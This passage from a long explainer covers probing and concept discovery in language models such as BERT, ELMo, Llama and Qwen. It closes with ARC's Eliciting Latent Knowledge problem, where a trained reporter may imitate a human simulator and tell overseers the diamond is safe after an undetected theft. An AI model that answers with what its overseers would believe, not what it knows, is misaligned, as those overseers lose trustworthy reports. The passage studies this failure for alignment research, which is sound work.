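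To see what BERT adds in practice, Pimentel and colleagues compared its multilingual version with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. For English tags, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. BERT's activations left 0.23 bits and fastText's vectors left 0.39, so context removed only another 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. BERT did better than fastText in just five of eleven languages, never by more than 9%. On dependency labels, it did better in every language, but by at most 12%, in English, and by less than 5% in five languages.

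These results bear on whether a probe is reading dependency relations specifically. A probe that receives the vectors for "chef" and "was" can often predict "subject" from the two words alone, so a high score on such a task is mostly evidence about the words rather than the relation between them.

The argument doesn't show that probing is pointless, though. Some of the estimated gains for tags were negative. The theory rules this out because BERT's activations determine which word they belong to. The activations contained the information, but with limited training data the probes hadn't learned to extract it. So the difficulty of extraction matters, and mutual information doesn't measure it. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and urge researchers to define ease of extraction properly.

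### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a way to measure that ease. Suppose Alice has a text's activations and its tags, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the tags in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct tag a probability of p, sending that tag takes −log₂ p bits, which is one bit when p is 50% and about 0.015 bits when p is 99%.

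Bob doesn't have the probe, however, so the total number of bits has to include getting it to him. In one version of the method, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the tags without any probe, which takes about 5.5 bits per tag when there are 45 possible tags. She and Bob then train identical probes on those tags and use them to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat this until Bob has all the tags. The later tags take few bits if they follow a simple pattern in the activations, because the probe learns it early, but many if the probe has to memorise them word by word.

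Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo and Hewitt and Liang's random tags, using a probe with two hidden layers:

| Activations | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags (kilobits) | Code length, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 (no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

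At layer 0, the probe predicts random tags more accurately than real ones, but the random tags take about 75% more bits to transmit. When Voita and Titov varied the probe's size and depth, accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order in 8 of 10 settings, and code length never did. Code length also varied less between training runs, whereas accuracy was sometimes higher for layer 1 and sometimes for layer 2. A second way of calculating code length, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave similar results. It also removes units the probe doesn't need, which at layer 1 left hidden layers of 55 and 35 units for real tags, and 272 and 260 for random ones.

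The method also gives a sense of how much ELMo's training contributes. Sending a set of dependency labels took 175 kilobits with context-free vectors, 106 with an untrained context layer and 74 with the trained one. About two thirds of the saving came from mixing in the neighbouring words with random weights.

Description length is a good answer to the worry that the probe learned the task itself, since the score includes the effort needed to extract the labels. But it can't identify what the probe is reading. In the invented model that tracks only a number's size, "ordinal" labels would compress well, even though the model has no variable for them. A short code shows that the activations have a strong, simple relation to a scheme's labels, but the activations of a model with different categories can have that relation too.

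### When schemes disagree

If a probe's result describes the model and not the labeling scheme, it shouldn't change much when researchers label the same sentences with a different scheme. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, tested this with semantic roles, which record who did what to whom. Linguists have several inventories of these roles. PropBank uses a few numbered labels, such as Arg0 and Arg1, whose exact meaning depends on the verb. VerbNet has about 30 named roles that verbs share, such as Agent and Recipient. FrameNet ties roles to a type of situation, so a purchase has a Buyer and a Seller.

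Kuznetsov and Gurevych used English sentences labeled under PropBank, VerbNet and FrameNet, and trained probes on multilingual BERT to predict each set of labels. The probes were 92% to 96% accurate, so all three schemes are decodable to a similar degree. But each probe also learned how much weight to give each of BERT's layers, and these weights differed between schemes. To represent the verb, the PropBank probe relied on the layers that a dependency probe uses, while the VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied on lower layers, which hold information about which word it is. The difference makes sense because PropBank stays close to syntax, while the other two schemes group verbs by meaning. A researcher who used only one scheme might therefore have concluded that BERT's handling of roles depends on syntax if the scheme was PropBank, or on word meaning if it was FrameNet.

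The German PropBank probe behaved like the VerbNet and FrameNet probes, although its labels look like those of the English PropBank. The German annotations began as FrameNet labels, which other researchers later converted to PropBank's numbers. The numbers stayed consistent within each FrameNet situation, so they did not mark the same distinctions as the English labels.

Schemes for dependency trees also differ. The tree for the chef sentence follows Stanford Dependencies, the scheme Hewitt and Manning used, which links "ran" to "to" and "to" to "store". Universal Dependencies, a scheme designed to work across languages, attaches words mainly to content words, so it links "ran" directly to "store" and makes "to" a dependent of "store". It also makes "was" a dependent of the phrase "out of food", which puts "was" two links from "chef" instead of one. A structural probe trained on Universal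 Dependencies trees would be fitted to different distances and learn a different B.

Hewitt and Manning anticipated some of this. They preferred distances partly because the choice of which word heads a phrase is somewhat arbitrary, and a model could encode different heads from the treebank's while still encoding roughly the same overall structure. The chef sentence supports this, because "was" is closer to "chef" than to "store" in both schemes. Still, across 13 languages, BERT and ELMo matched Universal Dependencies better than a variant of it that makes function words the heads, and the size of the advantage correlated with differences in tree shape.

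The claim that "the model has syntax" is hard to interpret in that case. Perhaps the model has something like a tree of its own, which happens to be closer to Universal Dependencies. Perhaps this kind of probe fits trees of one shape more easily, so the preference comes partly from the probe. Or the model may have no tree, only a collection of cues from which a probe can assemble either one. Kulmizev and Nivre give a reason to take that last possibility seriously. English uses word order to show who chased whom in "the dog chased the cat from the room", while Finnish uses case endings. They call such devices coding properties and distinguish them from the structure they express. A probe could get the same score in both languages by reading word positions in English and case endings in Finnish. They also object to treating syntax as one thing that a model either has or lacks, a view that a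 single average score encourages.

The safest claims are therefore those that hold under every reasonable annotation scheme. For example, BERT may represent that a verb's subject is closer to it in the parse tree than an intervening noun is. It is less likely to represent the exact link between "ran" and "store", which depends on the scheme. A claim that BERT represents dependency relations as one formalism defines them would require evidence that probes recover that formalism better than its rivals, by more than the shape of its trees would explain.

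### Probing as measurement

A probe can be worth running even if nobody believes that its labels are the model's own categories. More modestly, it measures the model against a labelling scheme that the researcher chose and published, and "82.5% of Stanford dependency links" is a good measurement of that kind. It allows comparisons between models, layers and languages, and anyone can repeat it with another scheme. Kuznetsov and Gurevych also suggest using probes to compare the formalisms themselves. Their German result supports this, since the probes detected a real difference in how the two sets of labels came about.

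This reading requires careful conclusions, which researchers haven't always drawn. In their abstract, Hewitt and Manning report evidence that "entire syntax trees are embedded implicitly in deep models' vector geometry", but they are more careful in their discussion section.

Linguists can also tolerate more error than elicitation researchers can. They have labels to check against, and their claims concern averages, so a probe that misses one link in six is still informative. If the labelling scheme suits the model badly, they get a poor description of the model, which someone else can improve by relabelling the sentences. An elicitation researcher who asks whether the diamond is safe can't rely on an average, because the one wrong answer may be the one given after a theft. In that setting, a poor fit between concepts produces a false report that the diamond is safe.

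### Grammaticality in newer models

Researchers ask similar questions about the successors to BERT and ELMo, which are now mostly of historical interest. In May 2026, Wang, Qiu and colleagues, in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, looked for a broader category than any link or tag, namely whether a sentence is grammatical. They tested six open models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families with one to nine billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

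Language models learn which text is likely, which isn't the same as learning which text is grammatical. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" contains a common mistake, so it is probably likelier than a long, correct sentence about a key too rusty for its keyhole. Some linguists have argued that language models can't distinguish likely text from grammatical text.

Wang and colleagues trained a linear probe without linguists' annotations. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged copies of them by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring ones. The probe learned to tell the originals from the damaged copies using the activations at the end of each sentence. They then tested it on collections in which people had paired or labelled good and bad sentences, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself".

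For Llama-3.1-8B, they compared the probe with the probability that the model itself gives to each sentence:

| Test | Probe | Sentence probability |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, ranking all sentences (AUROC) | 0.76 | about 0.60 |
| BLiMP, choosing within a matched pair (accuracy) | about 84% | 78% |
| CoLA (AUROC) | about 0.81 | about 0.69 |
| SyntaxGym (AUROC) | about 0.64 | about 0.53 |

The other five models showed the same pattern, though for OLMo-3-7B the two methods were almost level on matched pairs. But sentence probability did better on sentences that differ only in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probe's scores also correlated only weakly to moderately with the probabilities, so the probe isn't just measuring how likely a sentence is. A probe trained on English also worked in other languages. With Gemma-2-9B, it reached an AUROC of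 0.83 in Swedish, against 0.66 for probability, and 0.65 in Russian, against 0.47. It was slightly worse than probability at choosing between the sentences in Dutch pairs, and probes trained on other languages transferred less well.

This is stronger evidence than a high score on familiar data, because the training labels and the test labels came from different sources. A probe that had only learned to detect stray words would not be expected to flag "itself". But these are all tests of decodability, and the probe's category differs somewhat from the linguists' category. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.94 for agreement between a noun and a word like "these", but 0.64 for errors with quantifiers. Transfer also worked better in one direction. Probes trained on BLiMP's subtle errors detected damaged sentences almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.98, while probes trained on damaged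 sentences scored only 0.71 to 0.79 on BLiMP. Subtle errors may affect the same variable more weakly. Alternatively, the models may represent something like "this sentence has gone wrong", which covers most of what linguists call ungrammatical but has a different boundary.

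## Finding the linguistic categories a model forms by itself

If BERT sorts words in a way that linguists' labels don't capture, a probe trained on those labels loses a few points of accuracy but doesn't reveal the categories BERT uses. In *Asking without Telling*, Julian Michael, Jan Botha and Ian Tenney noted that most probing work starts from an existing scheme, such as Universal Dependencies or PropBank, and asked whether models like BERT and ELMo "latently hold their own ontologies as well".

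Michael and colleagues pointed out that grouping similar activations without labels tends to produce groups that reflect whatever dominates the activations, often just the identity of the word. They kept a very small amount of labelling to steer the search towards a particular part of grammar or meaning without specifying the categories in advance.

### Hidden classes behind a yes/no question

Their method, latent subclass learning, trains a probe on a yes/no question such as "Is this phrase a named entity?" In the annotation scheme they used, named entities include people and places, but also dates, numbers and percentages. The training data might mark "Marie Curie" and "last Tuesday" as "yes" and "the old chair" as "no", without mentioning that one is a person and the other a date. However, the probe has to calculate its answer from N unlabelled classes:

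P(yes | x) = σ(log Σ exp(W_i x))

The vector x is a phrase's activations after a small hidden layer, W_i is the row of weights for class i, and the sum runs over all N classes (Michael and colleagues used N = 32). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, and σ(log S) equals S/(1 + S), so a high score for any one class is enough for a "yes".

Suppose there are three classes and "Marie Curie" scores 2, 0 and −1 on them. Raising e to each score gives 7.39, 1 and 0.37, which add up to 8.76, so the probability of "yes" is 8.76/(8.76 + 1), or 90%. Dividing each of the three numbers by their sum gives class probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%, so the phrase goes into class 1. If "last Tuesday" scores −1, 2 and 0, its probability of "yes" is also 90%, but it goes into class 2. Training on yes/no labels depends only on the probability of "yes", so it doesn't determine whether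 people and dates end up in different classes.

Without further pressure, the probe has little reason to use more than a few of its classes. Michael and colleagues therefore added two penalties based on entropy, written H, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and log N when all N classes have equal shares. If C(x) stands for the class probabilities of phrase x, the penalties are

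batch penalty = log N − H(average of C(x) over the batch)

instance penalty = average of H(C(x)) over the batch

where a batch is a set of examples that the probe trains on together. The batch penalty is high when most phrases pile into the same few classes. The instance penalty is high when the probe can't decide which class a phrase belongs to. Training minimises the error on the yes/no question plus 1.5 times each penalty.

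Take a batch of four phrases, "Marie Curie", "Alan Turing", "last Tuesday" and "March 1912", and a probe with two classes:

| How the probe assigns the phrases | Batch penalty | Instance penalty | 1.5 × their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four entirely in class 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 1.04 |
| All four half in each class | 0 | 0.69 | 1.04 |
| People 90% in class 1, dates 90% in class 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
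| People entirely in class 1, dates entirely in class 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, class 1 has an average probability of (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.5, an even split, so the batch penalty is zero. The instance penalty is the entropy of each phrase, −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.33, using natural logarithms.

Grouping Curie with Tuesday and Turing with March would also bring both penalties to zero, because any even and confident division does. Which division the probe finds depends largely on which one is easy to draw from the activations. If it separates people from dates, that is much better evidence of a person category than a supervised probe could give, because nothing in the training data mentioned people.

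### Categories in ELMo and BERT

Michael and colleagues used a score called B-cubed to compare the hidden classes with human labels. A phrase's precision is the share of phrases in its hidden class that have the same human label, and its recall is the share of phrases with its human label that are in its hidden class. They averaged each measure over all phrases and combined the two averages into a single number, F1, which is 1 for a perfect match.

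They first tried the penalties on BERT-large. In the table below, "effective classes" is e raised to the entropy of the assignments. Ten equal classes count as ten, while one huge class and nine tiny ones count as little more than one.

| Probe for named entities | F1 | Effective classes | Classes each phrase is spread over | Yes/no accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one class | .23 | 1.0 | 1.0 | – |
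| Hidden classes, no penalties | .41 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 96% |
| Batch penalty only | .27 | 4.8 | 31.2 | 96% |
| Instance penalty only | .23 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 93% |
| Both penalties | .48 | 7.0 | 1.1 | 88% |
| Ordinary probe trained on the human labels | .87 | 8.6 | 1.9 | 94% |

Both bad solutions from the four-phrase example occurred in practice. With only the batch penalty, the probe spread each phrase over nearly all 32 classes, and with only the instance penalty, it put every phrase in the same class.

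In the main experiments, both models scored .50 overall on named entities, but they had formed different categories:

| Human label | BERT-large F1 | ELMo F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | .70 | .38 |
| Percentage | .60 | .28 |
| Organisation | .54 | .35 |
| Person | .48 | .81 |
| Event | .03 | .02 |
| Law | .02 | .01 |
| Language | .01 | .01 |

ELMo has a clear category for people, while BERT groups people with nationalities and with places such as countries. BERT breaks rare words, including many surnames, into pieces, and Michael and colleagues suggest that this may make personhood harder to pick up. They attribute the very low scores for events, laws and languages to a lack of specialised world knowledge. The rarity of these labels could be another reason, since the probe gains little under the batch penalty from setting aside a class for a handful of phrases.

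The annotators separated ordinals from cardinals, but neither model did. Both grouped small cardinals, up to about seven, with the ordinals and kept larger cardinals separate. The earlier invented example of a model that tracks only a number's size is based on this finding. But part of the boundary might reflect spelling rather than size, because newspapers usually write small numbers as words and large ones as digits, and ordinals are often words too.

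The probe divided semantic roles much more finely than PropBank does. PropBank's labels amount to 8.7 effective classes on this data, but the probe found 22.4 in ELMo and 18.7 in BERT. For Arg0, usually the one doing the action, BERT's classes had a precision of .52 and a recall of only .17, so the probe had split Arg0 across many classes. This is plausible because the meaning of PropBank's numbered roles varies a lot from verb to verb.

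A high number of classes is weak evidence by itself, because the batch penalty rewards it. The same paper also tested coreference, which is whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The human scheme for coreference has just one kind of "yes", but the probe found 14 to 16 effective classes in every model with context. Some of these could be real, such as pairs with a pronoun and pairs of repeated names, but no labels exist to check them against. The penalty alone doesn't guarantee a high count, though. With BERT's context-free word vectors, the probe found only 1.6 effective classes for coreference and 2.8 for semantic roles.

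Position in the sentence could also produce some of the role classes. Arg0 usually comes just before the verb and Arg1 just after it. The higher-numbered roles, which the probe tended to merge with phrases of time and place, are often prepositional phrases later in the sentence. So BERT may represent who did what to whom in fine detail, or it may group phrases by their position and wording.

### The gap between .48 and .87

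The ordinary supervised probe matched the human entity types with an F1 of .87, compared with .48 for the hidden classes. For dependency relations, the scores were .84 and .22. These gaps don't imply that about half of what supervised probes find is missing from the model.

Both probes read the same activations, so those activations contain the information behind the .87. But the gap suggests that the annotators' entity types aren't the most natural way to divide them up. A probe needs the type labels to find many of the boundaries between types, and if it is trained only to tell entities from other phrases, it groups the entities differently. The .87 therefore doesn't show that BERT itself sorts phrases into people, laws and languages.

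Some of the gap arises because B-cubed penalizes a model for splitting a human category. If a model identified people perfectly but split them into two equal classes, say athletes and everyone else, its precision would be 1 and its recall .5, for an F1 of .67, even though it made every distinction the annotators made and one more. B-cubed can also favor coarse classes. On semantic roles, the context-free vectors got .26, slightly above the .24 of both full models, because a few huge classes give high recall. Michael and colleagues therefore also checked which human labels shared a class more often than chance would predict. On that measure, the full models' classes were related to the human labels, while the context-free classes were almost unrelated to them.

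The method itself also limits what the probe can find. Adding the two penalties that keep its classes even and distinct cut accuracy on the yes/no question from 96% to 88%. Michael and colleagues chose the smallest hidden layer that kept 97% of the best yes/no performance. At that size, even a supervised probe sometimes did much worse than it could have, so the hidden classes may have missed structure that a larger probe would have found. How much each of these contributes to the gap is unknown, so .48 is a poor estimate of how much of BERT's ontology matches human concepts.

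### Clustering without a question

The yes/no question comes from a human scheme, and in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) objected that the question affects which categories turn up. They instead clustered BERT's activations directly, using about 210,000 words from news sentences, each represented by its activations in context. Their algorithm starts with every word in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose combination is tightest, until 1,000 are left.

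Three annotators then looked at 279 of the final layer's clusters, along with the sentences the words came from. They judged 243 (87%) to be meaningful and gave them names, which were often very specific. BERT had separate clusters for land, sea and flying animals, and for decimals that were percentages and decimals that were amounts of money. Part-of-speech tags put all these decimals in one category. Another cluster combined female family roles with jobs like "maid" and "housekeeper", even where the sentence didn't indicate anyone's sex.

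Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 clusters with existing schemes and counted a match when at least 90% of a cluster's words had the same tag. About 30% of the clusters matched a part-of-speech tag, and this rose to 50% when they merged the tags into nine broad ones. Of the other schemes, only capitalisation came close, at 23%. They assigned the part-of-speech tags with a classifier built on BERT, so the classifier's mistakes may have tended to agree with BERT's clusters.

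Of the 174 labels the annotators came up with, 152 concerned meaning and only one concerned syntax. This is weak evidence that BERT represents little grammatical information, because Dalvi and colleagues removed words like "of" and "the" before clustering. They also clustered single words, so their method can find "noun" but will have trouble finding "subject", which is a relation between two words.

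The 36 clusters that the annotators rejected matter most for ontology mismatch. Dalvi and colleagues called these clusters "uninterpretable" and allowed that BERT might have learned a relation that people can't comprehend. But they define a discovered concept as a cluster that people have given a linguistic meaning, so a category that people can't interpret never counts as discovered. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) similarly defines a concept as a human-understandable description of something the model represents. Some of the 36 are probably accidents of the clustering algorithm, which has to assign every word to a cluster. Telling those apart from real but unfamiliar categories would take the kind of tests that Pierucci and colleagues propose.

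### Machine-named clusters in newer models

This kind of clustering needs about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 words, and paying people to name the clusters is expensive. *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* (Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani, 2023) uses an algorithm that needs less memory and can handle larger models. *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?* (Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi, 2023) uses ChatGPT to name the clusters.

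Code makes an interesting test because a parser can give each symbol an exact grammatical type. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) clustered the activations of three code models. In one of them, CodeBERT, 328 of 350 clusters passed the 90% rule for some grammatical type, a much better match than BERT's clusters had with parts of speech. Spelling probably helps, since a symbol like "!=" is almost always a comparison. But those clusters covered only half of the parser's types, and some clusters mixed control flow, error handling and variable names and fit no single type.

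Computer science students named the first 500 clusters, and GPT-4o named later ones, with some mistakes. When the prompt left out the surrounding code, for example, GPT-4o labelled a cluster of "<" symbols "Opening Bracket", although the symbols marked constraints on types. Sharma and colleagues ended up with 21 clusters labelled "Unclear Behavioral Role".

In *Beyond Linear Concepts* (October 2026), Specht, Krey and colleagues clustered activations from newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Their algorithm doesn't have to put every token in a cluster, and it typically left out about 55% of them. It clustered about 65% of tokens in early layers but only 40% in later ones, so the clusters leave out most tokens in the layers where the models' representations are richest.

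Another language model, Mistral-Small-24B, then classified the clusters as semantic, syntactic, mixed or unclear. It called 46% of Llama's clusters semantic, 45% syntactic and 9% mixed; for Qwen the shares were 40%, 53% and 7%. That leaves almost none of the more than 20,000 clusters unclear, whereas people had rejected 13% of BERT's. The newer clusters may be cleaner because the algorithm had already discarded the stray tokens. Choosing between grammar and meaning is also easier than finding a name. But a language model may also report patterns that aren't there. In *Human-interpretable clustering of short-text using large language models* (2024), ChatGPT and human reviewers named groups of short texts. ChatGPT named every group, including some for which many reviewers had chosen "None", and even random groups scored well in absolute terms. Specht and colleagues treat the machine's labels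 only as hypotheses, which seems right.

They also ran a check that doesn't depend on how anyone names the clusters. If the clusters capture meaning, a sentence and its translation should activate similar ones. In Qwen3-8B, English sentences and their Mandarin translations shared 24% of their cluster membership, compared with 20% for randomly paired sentences. In GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English, the figure was 14% for both translated and random pairs. So Qwen's clusters capture some meaning common to both languages, though the difference is small.

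Clusters from different sizes of Qwen resembled each other closely, but clusters from Qwen and Llama did not. ELMo and BERT had also differed, with one separating people and the other dates. It may therefore make little sense to talk about the categories that language models form in general, rather than those a particular model family forms. Even familiar categories don't map neatly onto individual features. Using a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3-8B, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) found in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* that each part of speech corresponded to a group of features and that the groups overlapped.

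### High specificity, low power

Michael and colleagues describe latent subclass learning as a test with low power but high specificity, meaning that a positive result is rarely a false alarm. When ELMo's hidden classes reproduce the "person" label with an F1 of .81, the probe can't have copied the label, because it wasn't given the label in training. The class could still track something close to personhood, such as looking like a personal name, since the two would seldom differ in ordinary text.

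Because the test has low power, it often misses structure that exists. For relations between entities, such as who founded a company, human labels amount to 25 effective classes, and the probe found between two and four. Michael and colleagues think it unlikely that such specific relations are prominent in the activations. They may be right, but the low count doesn't show that the models lack these relations altogether.

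People also still choose the question, which affects the result. The probe found about 11 effective classes in BERT-large when the question was whether one word depends on another in a given direction, and 18.5 when the direction didn't count, with the same model and human categories. The first question may leave less room for classes based on word order, or tuning may have produced probes of different sizes. Either way, 11 and 18.5 can't both be the number of dependency types that BERT has. Clustering doesn't need such a question, but it requires other choices, including which words to keep, how to measure distance and how many clusters to make.

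Scoring also reintroduces human labels. B-cubed, the 90% rule and an annotator's "yes" all measure agreement with people, so they work well for confirming that a model has a familiar category but poorly for recognising any other kind. Researchers can avoid this by testing what a category does in the model. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, learned a set of categories from activations, then removed each one's direction and measured how far the model's confidence in its answer moved. On tasks like sorting news stories by topic, it moved by 0.09 to 0.20 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.03 to 0.12 for Llama-2-7B. This test would work just as well for a category without a name. Behaviour during training also provides evidence. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, found that when GPT-2 small learns a construction, behaviour that applies to a whole class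 of words appears earlier than behaviour specific to individual words. This is hard to explain if the classes exist only in the researchers' analysis.

Hidden classes are attractive for elicitation because they need few labels. In the SmartVault, people can always tell whether the footage shows a diamond. A researcher could train a probe on that question and see whether the "yes" cases fall into separate classes, one for real diamonds and one for convincing fakes, without anyone labeling a hidden theft. The batch penalty would discourage this split, though. If 1% of the "yes" cases were thefts, putting them in their own class would contribute only 0.06 to the entropy, while dividing the footage evenly into day and night would contribute 0.69. If a small class did appear, someone would still have to work out what it meant by looking at its members, and on camera the thefts would look exactly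 like the other "yes" cases.

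## Ontology mismatch in the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano and colleagues arrived at ontology mismatch by elimination. They treated the SmartVault problem as a game in which a builder proposes a way to train an honest reporter, and a breaker describes a situation where that training would produce a dishonest one. The breaker's situation only has to be possible, because the researchers want a method that works whatever goes on inside the predictor. But it must be a clear failure, in which the question has a plain answer, the predictor's forecast depends on that answer, and the reporter gives a different one. The builder's method may use only slightly more computation than training the predictor alone, since people would be tempted to leave out a safeguard that needed much more.

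The builder starts by training the reporter on easy cases, and the breaker responds with the human simulator. The builder then proposes three ways to get correct labels for harder cases.

### Better labels

A person can run the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws. The operator thinks of three and uses one of them to fake the picture. Someone watching the footage thinks of three different flaws, finds no sign of them and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator's label is "stolen", so a reporter that imitates the watcher gets this case wrong.

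The breaker then imagines a reporter that imitates a more thorough watcher who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter is wrong only when the predictor has missed the operator's trick, and then the direct translator is wrong too, so the labels no longer favour the translator. The two reporters still differ when the vault's AI uses something that no person knows about, such as a physical effect in transistors that corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless.

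If people lack the science, AI assistants could help them extend it. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that such assistants work well and describe their findings honestly. The breaker objects that this could still take too many resources. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, doesn't have to take steps that anyone can follow. A future version of AlphaFold, the network that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far fewer resources to train than a system that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. People might therefore never learn everything the predictor's forecasts depend on with the resources available, and a bad reporter could imitate the best-informed people those resources allow. Christiano and colleagues say only that this is plausible. A proof that large groups of people can learn anything gradient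 descent can, with similar resources, would defeat the objection.

In the last proposal, imitative generalization, people adopt what gradient descent finds. The method searches over possible changes to the human's Bayes net and keeps the one that lets people, with AI help, predict the footage best. People then use the improved net to run the vault and label the results. Ideally, the search would add variables for transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" unchanged.

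But the search selects for accurate predictions of footage, and the best net for this may have no variable for diamonds or robbers. People could then use it to predict pixels but would have no clear way to label anything else. Or the net may keep a variable called "diamond" that now tracks something different, such as whatever makes a diamond appear on screen. The authors consider this second outcome just as bad, and worse if nobody notices.

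| Who provides the labels | Bad reporter that fits them | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People watching the footage | Imitates a watcher | Misses tricks that watchers overlook |
| The person running the vault | Imitates a watcher who checks everything people know about | Misses tricks that use unknown science |
| People taught by AI assistants | Imitates the best-informed people within the budget | Misses tricks that use what only the predictor has learned |
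| People using the best net that gradient descent can find | May not be needed | The net may have no usable concept of a diamond, so people can't label the cases |

People might still be able to make sense of such a net by studying it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens handing us the code of the simulation we live in, along with a program that turns it into video. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the simulation's rules, but with the code running in front of us, we might work out fairly quickly which parts were people and chairs. The right correspondence between the net's variables and our concepts might even be obvious once someone found it. However, the builder needs to specify how people would recognise it for any net they might be given, and Christiano and colleagues have no procedure for this. Without one, they can't reliably get information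 about diamonds from the model, even though it predicts well.

When ARC announced the report, it described all the counterexamples as based on a mismatch between two Bayes nets. A reader objected that most of them didn't seem to be. The table supports the reader, since only its last row depends on such a mismatch. In the other three rows, people lack information or scientific knowledge, but their concepts are adequate. For example, anyone who learned about the transistor trick would understand that the diamond was gone.

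The authors replied that the early counterexamples were not solely about mismatch, but that everything after this point in the report was. They also explained that they always assume a correct translation exists and that the AI could find it fairly easily if training gave it a reason to, much as a quantum physicist can still talk about tables. They never meant a case where the AI lacks a concept. They worry that training may reward a different reporter. On this view, mismatch matters mainly because it can make the correct translation long or slow to compute.

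### Physics, sociology and messy mismatches

Christiano and colleagues describe three forms a mismatch could take. In the first, the predictor works at a lower level than people do, perhaps with atoms where people think of solid objects and liquids. Christiano and colleagues find this case useful for making up examples but don't expect it to happen. If it did, they think that scientists would have a good chance of working out how the small structures make up the familiar ones, and that the right translation would be relatively easy to pick out.

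The predictor could also work at a higher level than individual people. It might make long-range forecasts using unfamiliar principles about how ideas and societies change, without representing what any individual believes or wants. Those principles would still imply things about individuals, and the predictor would presumably be good at forecasting what individuals say. A reporter could then learn to repeat what people would say instead of working out what the principles imply about them.

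"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats "messy" mismatches as the most worrying kind. In these, the predictor's variables are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of human concepts, and may not be anything a person would call a concept. The model might mix rules of thumb about how to reason with beliefs about the world, or rely on a large web of correlations with no hierarchy. The paper's evidence is that researchers recognised only some of the computation in the language models of 2021. It acknowledges that these models may mostly use human concepts that nobody has located yet. The case for messy mismatches therefore rests on how little people knew about the inside of such models, and better knowledge could weaken or strengthen it.

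The authors were also unsure whether ontology identification was 50% or 5% of what remained to be solved. A predictor might train or run another model while making a forecast, for example to simulate quickly how certain objects interact. That inner model could contain knowledge too, and the reporter would have to solve a small elicitation problem for each new input. The authors call this difficulty learned optimization. They worked on ontology identification first because a solution for inner models would probably build on it.

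Developers could instead prevent mismatch by training the predictor to use human concepts. ARC objects that this could make the predictor less accurate. If the most accurate predictor uses unfamiliar variables, developers who restrict theirs to familiar ones will fall behind developers who don't. The approach may still be worthwhile in practice, particularly if the loss of accuracy is small or developers agree to accept it, but it doesn't meet the conditions of ARC's game.

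### The length of a translation

If labels can't distinguish the two reporters, training might still favour the translator because of how it works. The builder can add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = error on labelled questions + λ × penalty

where λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. Both reporters make no errors on the labelled questions, so the one with the smaller penalty wins.

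The simplest penalty is on the length of the reporter's description. At first sight this favours the translator, because a human simulator has to contain the human's whole model of the world, including how robbers behave, how cameras work and what people infer from what they see. A translator only has to specify where each human concept is located among the predictor's variables.

The problem is that the translator may need to refer to more variables as the predictor grows, while the simulator's length depends on the human's model and not on the predictor's size. Suppose, for illustration, that describing the human's model takes 1,000,000 bits, and that the translator needs 50 bits for each predictor variable it consults, to identify the variable and specify how to use it.

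| Variables consulted | Length of translator (bits) | Length of simulator (bits) | Shorter reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1,000,000 | Translator |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | Translator |
| 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Neither |
| 100,000 | 5,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Simulator |

The break-even point is 1,000,000 / 50 = 20,000 variables. Above that, a penalty on length selects the human simulator. Training a separate reporter for each kind of question shortens the translator, because it then needs only a few concepts. But with a large enough predictor, even this translator could be longer than the human simulator.

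Christiano and colleagues give a more exact example using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. The people in the example see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They explain what they see with a short list of objects that stay still, flicker or drift across the grid. The predictor tracks individual cells. To report whether an object is present, the translator has to contain the object's exact pattern of cells, and a pattern with twice as many cells needs a description about twice as long. The people's rules for how the object behaves grow much more slowly, so for large enough objects the simulator is shorter than the translator.

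The argument depends on the translation being irregular, though, because a large predictor doesn't by itself make the translator long. The loop that finds the diamond among the SmartVault predictor's coordinates may read billions of positions, but the program is short because it applies the same instruction to each. Fifty bits per variable is only realistic when every variable needs its own instruction, which is closer to the messy kind of mismatch than to the physics kind.

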